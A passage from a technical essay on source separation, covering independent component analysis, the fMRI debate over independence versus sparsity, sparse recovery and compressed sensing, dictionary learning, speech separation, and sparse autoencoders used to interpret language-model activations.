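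Fourth powers also make the method sensitive to outliers. In a recording of 1,000 samples, one click at ten standard deviations adds 10 to the average of y⁴, which is only 3 for a Gaussian. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* shows that almost any error function can replace the cube as the basis of a score, including functions that outliers affect much less.

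### Infomax and the ten speakers

Bell and Sejnowski, in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, approached the problem through information theory. Their network multiplies the recordings by a matrix W, adds a constant to each result, and passes it through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which squeezes it between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W to make the joint entropy of the outputs as large as possible. For two outputs this entropy is

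H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂),

where I is the mutual information, which is zero only if the outputs are independent. Raising the joint entropy therefore tends to reduce the dependence between the outputs. The method's name, infomax, comes from the information that passes through the network.

Each change to W is proportional to (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ. The first term grows very large when two rows of W become nearly the same, which pushes the rows apart so that different outputs carry different voices. The second term stops the outputs from sticking at 0 or 1.

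The rule can fail, however, because the total also includes the separate entropies H(y₁) and H(y₂), and a mixture might raise these by more than it raises I. Bell and Sejnowski addressed this by choosing a curve that suits the sources. An output has the highest possible entropy when it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which happens when the curve matches the cumulative distribution of the source. Using the standard S-shaped curve amounts to guessing that the sources are super-Gaussian, as speech usually is.

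In one test, Bell and Sejnowski took five three-second recordings of speech from three people and mixed them with random weights between 0.2 and 4, which made each mixture incomprehensible. They fed the network about 500,000 randomly chosen time points. On average, 95% of each output came from a single voice, and the remaining interference was inaudible. The algorithm converged in every test with two to ten sources, and they reported near-perfect separation of ten speech signals. The earlier Herault–Jutten network had not converged on their data with more than two sources. Because Bell and Sejnowski's network received the time points in random order, it did not use information about how speech changes over time, which other separation methods do use.

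This was strong evidence for the method, because Bell and Sejnowski had the original voices and could directly check WA, the product of the unmixing and mixing matrices. But the computer had mixed the recordings without noise or delay, and with exactly as many mixtures as voices.

In a real room, sound needs time to travel. At 8,000 samples a second, a voice reaches a microphone one metre farther away about 23 samples later, so the two microphones never record the same instant of speech in the same sample. With echoes as well, every weight in the mixing matrix becomes a list of weights, one for each delay:

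xᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Σ_d aᵢⱼ(d) sⱼ(t − d).

If echoes last 0.3 seconds, two voices and two microphones have 9,600 unknown weights instead of four. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged that their mixing was not equivalent to mixing in a room. In *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (1995), they used a variant of the network to cancel unknown echoes in a speech signal.

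A common approach is to split the recordings into frequency bands, where a delay becomes approximately a multiplication, and run ICA in each band. ICA doesn't determine the order of its outputs, so the first output might be one speaker at 500 Hz and the other at 600 Hz. The outputs must then be matched across bands to reconstruct each voice. Independence also doesn't determine the tone of each voice, because a muffled copy of one voice is as independent of the other speaker as the original is.

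### One recording with two explanations

Sparsity and independence are easy to confuse because sparse signals are usually far from Gaussian. Suppose a source is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Its second and fourth powers both average p, so its excess kurtosis is p/p² − 3 = 1/p − 3.

| Probability of being active | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
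| 1 | −2 |

ICA can very easily find a source that is active 1% of the time. It can also detect a source that is always active, because that source's excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. The hard case is a source that is active a third of the time (p = 1/3). This source is not Gaussian, and Comon's theorem covers it, but its excess kurtosis is zero, so a method that uses only kurtosis can't distinguish two such sources from their mixtures.

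The two assumptions can also give different answers from the same data. Suppose two sensors record only the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often and in random order. Two pairs of sources fit these data perfectly.

| | Sources along the diagonals | Sources along the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both always active, with independent signs | Exactly one active at a time |
| Independent | Yes | No |
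| Active sources per moment | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute strengths, columns of length 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis of each source | −2 | −1 |

ICA returns the diagonals, and a method that minimises either L0 or the l1 norm returns the axes. If the true sources are dense and independent, ICA is right and the sparse method returns their sum and difference as two sources that take turns. The sparse method is right if the true sources really do take turns, but the recording alone doesn't show which is the case. Sources that take turns are pairwise mean independent, but that isn't enough for ICA to recover them here. When Ribot and colleagues use fourth-order statistics, they also require the sources to have different fourth cumulants (for sources of variance 1, different excess kurtoses), and here both values are −1.

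ICA can sometimes recover sources that are dependent. If ten sources take turns in the same way, each has an excess kurtosis of 7, compared with 2 for an equal mixture of two and −2 for an equal mixture of all ten. FastICA can then find the true sources even though they are strongly dependent.

A method that whitens the signals and then rotates them can't recover correlated sources exactly, because its outputs are always uncorrelated. Suppose that two sources are each active 10% of the time and both active 5% of the time, with independent random strengths between 0 and 1. Their correlation is about 0.32, so no rotation of the whitened signals recovers them. A sparse method can still find them, because the samples in which only one source is active lie on two lines through the origin, one for each source.

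### The dispute over brain scans

Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) have disputed whether ICA works because of independence or because of sparsity. An fMRI scanner tracks blood flow in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Analysts commonly model each scan as a weighted sum of fixed activity maps, with weights that change over time. They then run ICA with voxels in place of moments in time, so two maps are independent if the value of one at a randomly chosen voxel gives no information about the other's value there.

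In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues saw no physical reason why maps of brain activity should be independent. The usual defence was that small, well-separated maps are nearly independent. If two maps cover 4% and 5% of the brain, independence requires them to overlap on 0.2% of it, which is hardly different from no overlap. Daubechies and colleagues argued that the two most popular algorithms, infomax and FastICA, succeeded because of sparsity itself.

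Their main simulations used pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, each containing a rectangular box. Pixel values varied randomly around 2 inside the box and around −1 outside it. The boxes covered 15% and 20% of their pictures, so the two pictures were independent when the boxes overlapped on 3% of the pixels. The algorithms received two mixtures of the pictures, with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7).

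| Overlap of the boxes | Variation inside the boxes | Pictures independent | Infomax and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Wide | Yes | Separated them |
| 3% | Narrow | Yes | Failed |
| None | Wide | No | Separated them |
| None | Narrow | No | Separated them |

FastICA and infomax failed on an independent pair and succeeded on a dependent pair that differed only in the position of one box. A slower ICA algorithm that learned the distributions of the sources separated the independent pair and did less well on the dependent one. Daubechies and colleagues then moved one box in small steps, with 99 random draws at each position. With small boxes, covering 4% and 5% of the picture, both FastICA and infomax worked at every position. With medium boxes and with large ones, covering about half the picture, FastICA did best at the independent position, while infomax worked only when the boxes barely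 overlapped. Box size affected success much more than independence did.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of the source, which is the whole picture, including the background. For medium and large boxes with narrow variation, this distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. The default infomax curve assumes a single peak with heavy tails, and this version of FastICA relies on kurtosis, so both should fail there whether or not the sources are sparse. The same explanation fits the success with wide variation, where the excess kurtoses of the medium boxes work out at about 0.8 and 0.6.

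To isolate the effect of the distribution, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with the same distributions as the boxes and mixed them with 100 random matrices. They added a setting of infomax for sub-Gaussian sources and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many kinds of distribution. They also added a box that covers nearly the whole picture, a size chosen to give the highest kurtosis. In the table, 0 means perfect separation, and they counted values below 0.1 as good.

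| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, super-Gaussian | Infomax, sub-Gaussian | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues put most weight on the bottom row, which contains the sources they counted as least sparse. The default algorithms did best on these sources, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because ICA first subtracts the average. In a picture that is nearly all box, that leaves values near zero everywhere except in a small region, so the centred picture is sparse. Calhoun and colleagues noted that the measure of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

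The row for large boxes is more convincing. Sources that are active on half the picture aren't sparse relative to any baseline, yet two of the algorithms separated them almost perfectly. The earlier failures on these sources therefore came from a mismatch between the algorithm and the sources' distribution, and ICA in general does not need sparsity.

But the new simulations contained only independent sources. They don't explain why the default algorithms separated medium boxes that didn't overlap but failed on overlapping boxes with the same near-Gaussian distributions. Calhoun and colleagues answered that ICA was already well known to separate some dependent sources. That is true, but it also means that success with one of these algorithms is not evidence that the sources are independent.

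The two groups also disagreed about a scatter plot of the kind that often illustrates ICA. At each moment one of two sources, chosen at random, was drawn from a wide Gaussian and the other from a Gaussian ten times narrower. Daubechies and colleagues mistakenly described the components as Gaussian and concluded that only sparsity could explain why the algorithms separated them. A source that switches between a wide and a narrow Gaussian has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and Calhoun and colleagues measured excess kurtoses of 3.1 and 3.5. The sum of the two sources is exactly Gaussian, because one wide and one narrow Gaussian always contribute to it. An algorithm that looks for non-Gaussian outputs therefore moves away from the sum and towards the sources. Daubechies and colleagues were right that the sources are dependent, since a large value of one makes a large value of the other unlikely.

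Daubechies and colleagues also had evidence from real scans. They first reanalysed scans of people looking at eight categories of image, such as faces, houses and shoes, which produce heavily overlapping patterns. Infomax maps gave the correct category 89% of the time and FastICA maps 82%, compared with 96% for the original analysis. But the algorithms found these maps only after the researchers had spliced together the blocks for each category, and the splicing did much of the separation in advance.

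They also designed an experiment to mirror the boxes. Three subjects watched two flashing wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disk, that switched on and off at different times. With an overlap of 40 degrees, the wedges were independent within the disk, because each covered a third of the other and a third of the disk. Other sessions had no overlap or a larger one, and runs with a single wedge provided reference maps. When the analysis included only the voxels that responded to the disk, the independent wedges gave at best slightly better results than the others. Including more of the brain, which made each map a smaller share of the region analysed, improved the results in most cases, even though the scoring favoured the smallest region.

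Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse the wedge scans, but their objection to the boxes applies here too. An idealised map that is on in a third of the voxels and off in the rest has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, which has the wrong sign for the default infomax curve. If the same active voxels make up 5% of a larger region, the excess kurtosis is 15. Adding inactive voxels therefore made the maps sparser and also brought their distribution closer to the one the algorithm assumes, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

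For heavy-tailed sources, the two explanations are also close mathematically. Daubechies and colleagues point out that if we assume independent Laplace sources and Gaussian noise, the most probable sources minimise the squared misfit plus a multiple of the l1 norm, which is the usual objective of a sparse method. Default infomax makes a similar assumption about the distribution of the sources, so we can't tell from its success on sparse maps whether independence or sparsity was responsible.

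A later study by Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Tülay Adalı, one of Calhoun's co-authors, combined the independence and sparsity assumptions. *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity* (2017) added an l1 penalty to ICA-EBM and tested it on 20 simulated independent sources with 1,000 samples each. The penalty improved the separation when the sources were very sparse, but plain ICA-EBM did better as they became denser. Sparsity can thus add useful information even when the sources are independent, at least in short recordings. Boukouvalas and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by grid search and left open how to choose it automatically when the true sources are unknown.

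## When there are more sources than sensors

Wang and Seigal's theorem shows that independence can identify a mixing matrix even when speakers outnumber microphones. But knowing the matrix perfectly is then not enough to recover the voices. With three voices and two microphones, every moment gives two equations in three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of voices fit the recording.

### Three directions in a plane

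The colour example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has the smallest matrix of this kind. Its columns are the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the reading unchanged.

If only the first source is active, at strength 1, the strengths (1, 0, 0) give the same reading as (2, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). Only (1, 0, 0) has a single non-zero entry, so sparsity identifies it. Two active sources are harder to identify. All four answers below give the reading (3/2, √3/2).

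| Strengths | Non-zero entries | l1 norm | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 | No |
| (0, −1, −2) | 2 | 3 | No |
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 6 | Yes |

Counting non-zero entries doesn't distinguish between the first three. Minimising the l1 norm selects the second, which is wrong if the first is true. But if strengths can't be negative, as with the colours, (2, 1, 0) is the only answer with at most two active sources.

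Non-negativity isn't enough without sparsity here, since (3, 2, 1) is also a non-negative solution. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that at least 2p + 1 sensors are necessary for every non-negative code with p active sources to be the only non-negative solution, so even one active source requires three sensors. Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias note in *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) that, with enough sensors and a suitable matrix, a non-negative solution can be unique without requiring sparsity.

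### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. The size of the smallest dependent set in a matrix is called its spark. For the three vectors it is 3, because no two of them lie on one line but all three add up to zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries is the sparsest one that fits. If two different codes give the same reading, their difference gives zero, so it must have at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. This is impossible if each code has fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries. With a spark of 3, the guarantee therefore covers only one active source. With n sensors the spark can't exceed n + 1, and a matrix of random Gaussian numbers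 reaches this limit.

Even a unique answer can be hard to find. Trying every set of 10 columns out of 200 means checking about 22 quadrillion sets, and the general problem is NP-hard. Basis pursuit is a shortcut that minimises the l1 norm of the source strengths instead of the number of active sources. Orthogonal matching pursuit, another shortcut, adds one source at a time. It picks the column that overlaps most with the reading, refits the strengths of all the columns picked so far, subtracts their combined contribution from the reading, and repeats with the remainder.

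We can tell when the first pick is safe from the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two columns. Suppose that k sources are active, that all columns have length 1 and that the strongest source has strength 1. The overlap of its column with the reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other active sources can cancel at most μ. The overlap of an inactive column is at most kμ. The pick must therefore be an active source if

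k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The same argument applies to the later picks, and basis pursuit succeeds under the same condition. The three vectors have μ = 0.5, the lowest possible value for three columns in a plane, so the condition again allows one active source.

Coherence is easy to compute but pessimistic, since it assumes that all the overlaps add up in the worst way. The restricted isometry property concerns groups of columns instead of pairs. A matrix has this property for k sources, with constant δ, if every code with at most k non-zero entries gives a reading between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times as long as the code itself. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a theorem of Candès and Tao that if the property holds for 2k sources with δ = 0.41, minimizing the l1 norm recovers every code with k active sources, and a little noise causes only a limited error. The theorem needs 2k because two codes with k active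 sources can differ in 2k places, and the matrix must not map that difference to zero. Any two of the three vectors satisfy the property with δ = 0.29.

### The counting rule of compressed sensing

Compressed sensing applies these results to record a sparse signal with fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Its users know the matrix, because they design it, and random matrices work well. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that if the matrix has independent Gaussian entries,

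n = 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 + 1

sensors are enough for the l1 norm to recover a code with k active sources out of m, with high probability. The usual rule of thumb keeps only the first term, n ≥ 2k ln(m/k). For 20 active sources out of 10,000, the full formula gives 275 sensors and the rule of thumb 249.

Donoho and Tanner (2005) showed in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that when sources far outnumber sensors, the threshold itself lies near n = 2k ln(m/n), or about 164 sensors in the same example. In principle, 2k + 1 = 41 random measurements determine the code, but finding it from so few generally requires searching through sets of columns.

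The next table compares the limits for 100 sensors and 200 sources whose strengths can have either sign. The test figure comes from Bruckstein and colleagues, who used a random matrix with coherence 0.424 and ran 100 trials for each number of active sources. The entries marked "large problems" are scaled down from limits that Donoho and Tanner calculated for much larger matrices of the same proportions.

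| Criterion | Active sources allowed |
|---|---|
| Guarantee from coherence | 1 |
| l1 norm recovers every pattern (large problems) | About 9 |
| Formula from *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* | 15 |
| l1 norm and matching pursuit both reliable in tests | 26 |
| l1 norm recovers a typical pattern (large problems) | About 38 |
| Sparsest code is certain to be unique | 50 |

If strengths can't be negative, the figures of 38 and 9 rise to about 56 and about 13. Donoho and Tanner found that this advantage fades when the sources far outnumber the sensors.

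The counting rule assumes that the matrix is random and known, the inactive sources are exactly zero, there is no noise, and the active sources are chosen independently of the matrix. An adversary who could choose the pattern of active sources after seeing the matrix would reduce the tolerable number of active sources by a factor of about e, or 2.7, when sources far outnumber sensors. Even without an adversary, the rule may overestimate this number if sources that tend to occur together also have similar columns in the matrix.

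### Learning the dictionary from the data

Interpretability researchers don't know the dictionary in advance, so they must learn both the directions and the codes from the data. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this problem to neuroscience in 1996 under the name sparse coding. They learned a dictionary from small patches of photographs of natural scenes and obtained localised, oriented stripes, similar to the patterns that excite many cells in the visual cortex.

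Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which such a dictionary is unique. They assume that each data point is an exact sum of at most k columns, and that two different codes of this kind never give the same point. If the data contain k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k sources, then with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with equally sparse codes matches the original up to the order and scale of its columns, whichever algorithm found it.

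The case k = 2 shows why sources have to occur in varied combinations. Samples with sources 1 and 2 active fill one plane, those with sources 1 and 3 active fill another, and the two planes intersect along the direction of source 1. If sources 1 and 2 only ever appeared together, with independent strengths of either sign, we could recover their plane from the data but not the two directions within it, because any other pair of directions in that plane would fit with equally sparse codes.

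However, requiring every combination takes a lot of data. With 1,000 sources and five active at a time, there are about 8 trillion combinations, so meeting the theorem's condition takes about 50 trillion samples. That many is sufficient, but probably far more than necessary.

Some evidence suggests that dictionary learning works well on ordinary data. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used random weights to compress image patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, as expected after random mixing, but correlating the new codes with the original patches recovered the familiar stripes. The compression had preserved the codes, although this shows only that the decompositions of the original and compressed patches agree, since nobody knows the true sources of a photograph.

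Random activity can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to determine the dictionary. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied square dictionaries, with n sources and n sensors. They let each source be active independently with the same small probability and gave it a random strength of either sign. On the order of n log n samples then determine the dictionary with high probability. To show this, they considered each source across all samples rather than all the sources in one sample. If two independent sources are each active 10% of the time, a weighted sum of them is active 19% of the time, so the true sources are the sparsest signals that can be made by combining the sensors.

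Spielman and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that searches for such signals with the l1 norm. They proved that it recovers the dictionary when up to about √n sources are active at once, given on the order of n² log² n samples. With more than roughly √(n log n) active sources, algorithms of this type fail with high probability.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied whether the l1 norm has a minimum at the true dictionary. When the dictionary is unknown, the problem isn't convex, and every reordering or sign flip of the true dictionary gives another minimum. They proved that a square dictionary with sufficiently incoherent columns is a local minimum, with high probability, once the number of samples reaches the order of n log n. The result holds even when many samples aren't sparse. In one two-dimensional experiment, each source had a 70% chance of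 being active, so both were active in about half the samples, yet the l1 norm had no false minimum. But a local minimum only helps a training procedure that starts near enough to reach it, and two dimensions is the smallest possible case.

None of these three results combines more sources than sensors with a practical number of samples. Superposition would require both.

### Sparsity depends on the representation

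Engineers did separate more voices than they had microphones, but they first had to find a representation in which speech is sparse. A steady tone is non-zero at almost every sample but needs only one frequency, while a click occupies one sample but spreads over all frequencies. No signal is very sparse in both time and frequency. Bruckstein and colleagues show that a signal of n samples has at least 2√n non-zero entries in time and frequency combined, which is 64 for 1,024 samples.

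Speech lies between these extremes. The short-time Fourier transform cuts a recording into short overlapping windows and measures each frequency within each window. A small share of these time-frequency points carries most of a voice's energy, and two voices are seldom strong at the same points. The transform is linear, so x = As still holds at every point, with the same mixing matrix. In *Blind Source Separation by Sparse Decomposition in a Signal Dictionary*, Zibulevsky and Pearlmutter (2001) therefore proposed choosing a representation in which the sources are sparse before unmixing them.

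Bofill and Zibulevsky (2001), in *Underdetermined blind source separation using sparse representations*, used two mixtures. Wherever one source dominates, the pair of readings lies on the line of that source's column in the mixing matrix, so they could find both the number of sources and the matrix from the directions where readings cluster. They then split each reading between the two neighbouring directions that enclose it, which gives the solution with the smallest l1 norm. Speech and music weren't sparse enough as raw waveforms, but after the transform the method separated up to six sources. The recordings they published online include four voices, five songs and six flutes.

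Their mixtures had no delays. The DUET method in Yılmaz and Rickard's *Blind Separation of Speech Mixtures via Time-Frequency Masking* allows one delay for each speaker.

1. Transform both recordings and divide the second by the first at every time-frequency point. If only one speaker is active there, the size of the ratio gives that speaker's relative loudness at the two microphones, and its phase gives the delay.
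2. Plot all the points by loudness and delay, weighted by their energy. Each speaker produces a peak.
3. Assign every point to the speaker whose peak explains it best. This gives each speaker a mask, a map of the points to keep.
4. Apply each mask to one of the recordings and transform the result back into sound.

The microphones must be close together, because a long delay can produce the same phase difference as a short one. At 16,000 samples a second, they can be at most about 2 cm apart.

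Yılmaz and Rickard scored a mask by taking the energy it keeps from the intended voice, subtracting the energy it lets through from the other voices, and dividing by the intended voice's total energy, so a perfect mask scores 1. They compared DUET's masks with the best possible masks, which they built from the separate recordings. The table gives average scores over the speakers.

| Mixture | DUET | Best possible masks |
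|---|---|---|
| Three voices, room without echoes | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Five voices, room without echoes | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Ten voices, mixed by computer | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Three voices, office with echoes | 0.48 | 0.86 |

Ten voices came out barely intelligible. The failure in the office is more instructive because it shows that sparse sources don't help much if the model of how they combine is wrong. The best masks did almost as well there as in the room without echoes, because the voices still overlapped little in time and frequency. But each voice reached the microphones along many paths, while DUET modeled it with a single loudness and delay.

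### What clean recordings made possible

Yılmaz and Rickard described finding the masks from one recording, without outside knowledge, as an open problem. Trained neural networks now separate voices recorded by a single microphone, but they use a great deal of outside knowledge. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) reports that transformers and state-space models, another architecture for sequences, have become dominant in the field. The standard benchmark, WSJ0-2mix, consists of two people reading from the Wall Street Journal at once. On it, a network called MossFormer2 improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 24.1 decibels, a factor of about 260.

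*Advances in Speech Separation* (2025) credits much of the field's progress to high-quality datasets. Researchers make the mixtures by adding recordings of single speakers, so they have the correct output for every training example. A network trained on these examples can learn what voices sound like, so it doesn't need a general assumption such as sparsity or independence.

Noise in the recordings also limits the method. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (2025) shows that the reference recordings in WSJ0-2mix contain noise, so a network would be penalized for recovering the speech without it. The study also warns that networks overfit to artificial mixtures. Still, networks can work in real rooms. *Predictive-Generative Drift Decomposition for Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2026) tested a trained system on 330 single-microphone recordings of two people reading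 aloud at once in meeting rooms. Speech recognition on the separated voices had a word error rate of 8.9%. A further processing step improved the voices on three automatic quality measures but raised the error rate to 9.4%.

Interpretability researchers can't train a separator in this way, because they have no recordings of single features.

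## Splitting network activations with sparse autoencoders and with ICA

Interpretability researchers can't record single features, so they need a general assumption about how features behave, and most assume sparsity. Part of the case for sparsity comes from small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, which represented all five features in two dimensions only when the features were rarely active.

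### Why rare features share dimensions

These networks compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuild the original list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

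The smallest case with more features than dimensions has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average for the second, or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. With opposite directions, if only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8, and the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are correct at 0.8 and 0. If both features are active at 0.8, then h = 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0.

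Sharing therefore helps if the features are rarely active together. Suppose both features matter equally and each is active with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The average error is p/3 − p²/4 when the first feature has the dimension to itself and p²/3 when the two share it, so sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003. Without the ReLU, the first feature would produce a false output of −0.8 for the second, and sharing in this way would at least double the error at every p. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension.

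*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of network, describes a partial phase of superposition in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, but not all of them.

These experiments show what sparse features would lead to, but the sparsity was built into the artificial data. The networks also learned to reproduce their features, while a language model learns to predict the next token. Bricken and colleagues show why this difference matters with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four features that never occur together and predict four different tokens. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. This was one reason they gave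 up trying to train networks whose neurons would each have one meaning, and split the activations of an ordinary network instead.

### From an activation vector to a sparse code

They did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active latents. It processes an activation vector x as follows.

1. Subtract a constant vector b_d, which the SAE learns.
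2. Encoder: for each latent, compute a weighted sum of the result and add a bias. This gives one reading per latent, W_e(x − b_d) + b_e.
3. Threshold: apply ReLU, so that latents with negative readings are inactive. The remaining readings are the sparse code f.
4. Decoder: multiply each column of a second matrix W_d by the strength of its latent, add up the results and restore the constant, which gives x̂ = W_d f + b_d. The columns of W_d are the dictionary.

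Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

averaged over the data, where λ sets the price of the l1 norm. The columns of W_d again have a fixed length of 1, so that rescaling them can't lower the penalty.

The l1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly latents are active. If a single latent with true strength s is active and the SAE estimates its strength as f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. The penalty therefore takes λ/2 off every strength and removes latents weaker than that. Newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by changing the threshold. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopted, keeps the K largest readings for each token and needs no penalty, so researchers can set L0 directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed keeping an average of K per token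 across a batch, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). It leaves readings above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. They train on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient where the true one is zero or undefined.

The table applies each rule to the same readings of four latents: 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5 on one token, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0 on another.

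| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.85 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

Each rule makes an assumption about the features. TopK assumes that every token contains the same number of them, but a comma and a surname probably contain different numbers. BatchTopK sets only the average number per token, but *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that it still treats the codes of different tokens as independent. According to Bussmann and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs the activations of two language models better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU.

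### One pass instead of a search

Apart from the encoder, an SAE is close to the dictionary learning of the previous section.

| | Classical dictionary learning | Original SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Columns of a matrix, length at most 1 | Decoder columns, length 1 |
| Objective | Squared misfit plus l1 penalty | Squared misfit plus l1 penalty |
| Strengths | Usually of either sign | Never negative |
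| Finding the code | A new search for each data point | One linear layer and a threshold |
| Training | Alternate between codes and dictionary | Adjust encoder and decoder together |

A common search method starts from a code of zeros. In each round, it measures how much each direction overlaps with the part of the data point that the code doesn't yet reconstruct, and adds that overlap to the direction's strength. It then applies the penalty by lowering every strength slightly, and in the non-negative version it sets any negative strength to zero.

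The three unit vectors at 120 degrees show what the extra rounds achieve. With true strengths (2, 1, 0), the data point is (3/2, √3/2). If we ignore the small penalty, the first four rounds give

(1.5, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.75, 0), (1.88, 0.75, 0), (1.88, 0.94, 0),

and the search converges to (2, 1, 0). An SAE that uses the same vectors for its encoder and decoder, with no biases, computes exactly the first round and stops. It reports one active source at strength 1.5 and misses the other.

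An SAE can learn different encoder weights, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no weights recover every code if there are more sources than dimensions and at least two can be active at once. In the example, the first latent must equal 1 when the first source is active at strength 1, whether or not the second or third source is also active. Neither of those sources may contribute to the latent, so its weights must be perpendicular to both of their directions. Because the two directions span the plane, the weights must all be zero, and the latent can't detect the first source either. A bias doesn't help, because the latent has to match the source at every strength.

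O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code the amortisation gap, because training spreads the computation for the search over all data points. Their theorem covers the worst case, so an encoder could still be nearly right on most of the codes that actually occur. They note that earlier work proved guarantees of that kind.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proved a related limit for noisy data with sources that are either on or off. If two sources' directions overlap without being parallel, no single weighted sum of the data can be transformed into the correct probability that one of the sources is on. This is because evidence for one source can count against another. For example, wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is also wet, rain becomes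 more likely and the sprinkler less likely. A search can make this correction because each round accounts for what the other sources already explain.

#### How much the gap matters

In artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 sources active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues had each method learn both the dictionary and the codes. The codes from an iterative search correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's did. They then trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, over 406 million tokens. A second language model tried to predict which tokens would activate each latent from a written description of it. On a score where 1 is perfect, the median was about 0.6 for the SAE and 0.83 for a version with a two-layer encoder. The iterative search also scored about 0.6, despite its lead on artificial data, which O'Neill and colleagues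 attribute to poor tuning of the search. The results show that a different encoder can give latents that are easier to describe, but they don't show that this is because its codes are closer to the best ones.

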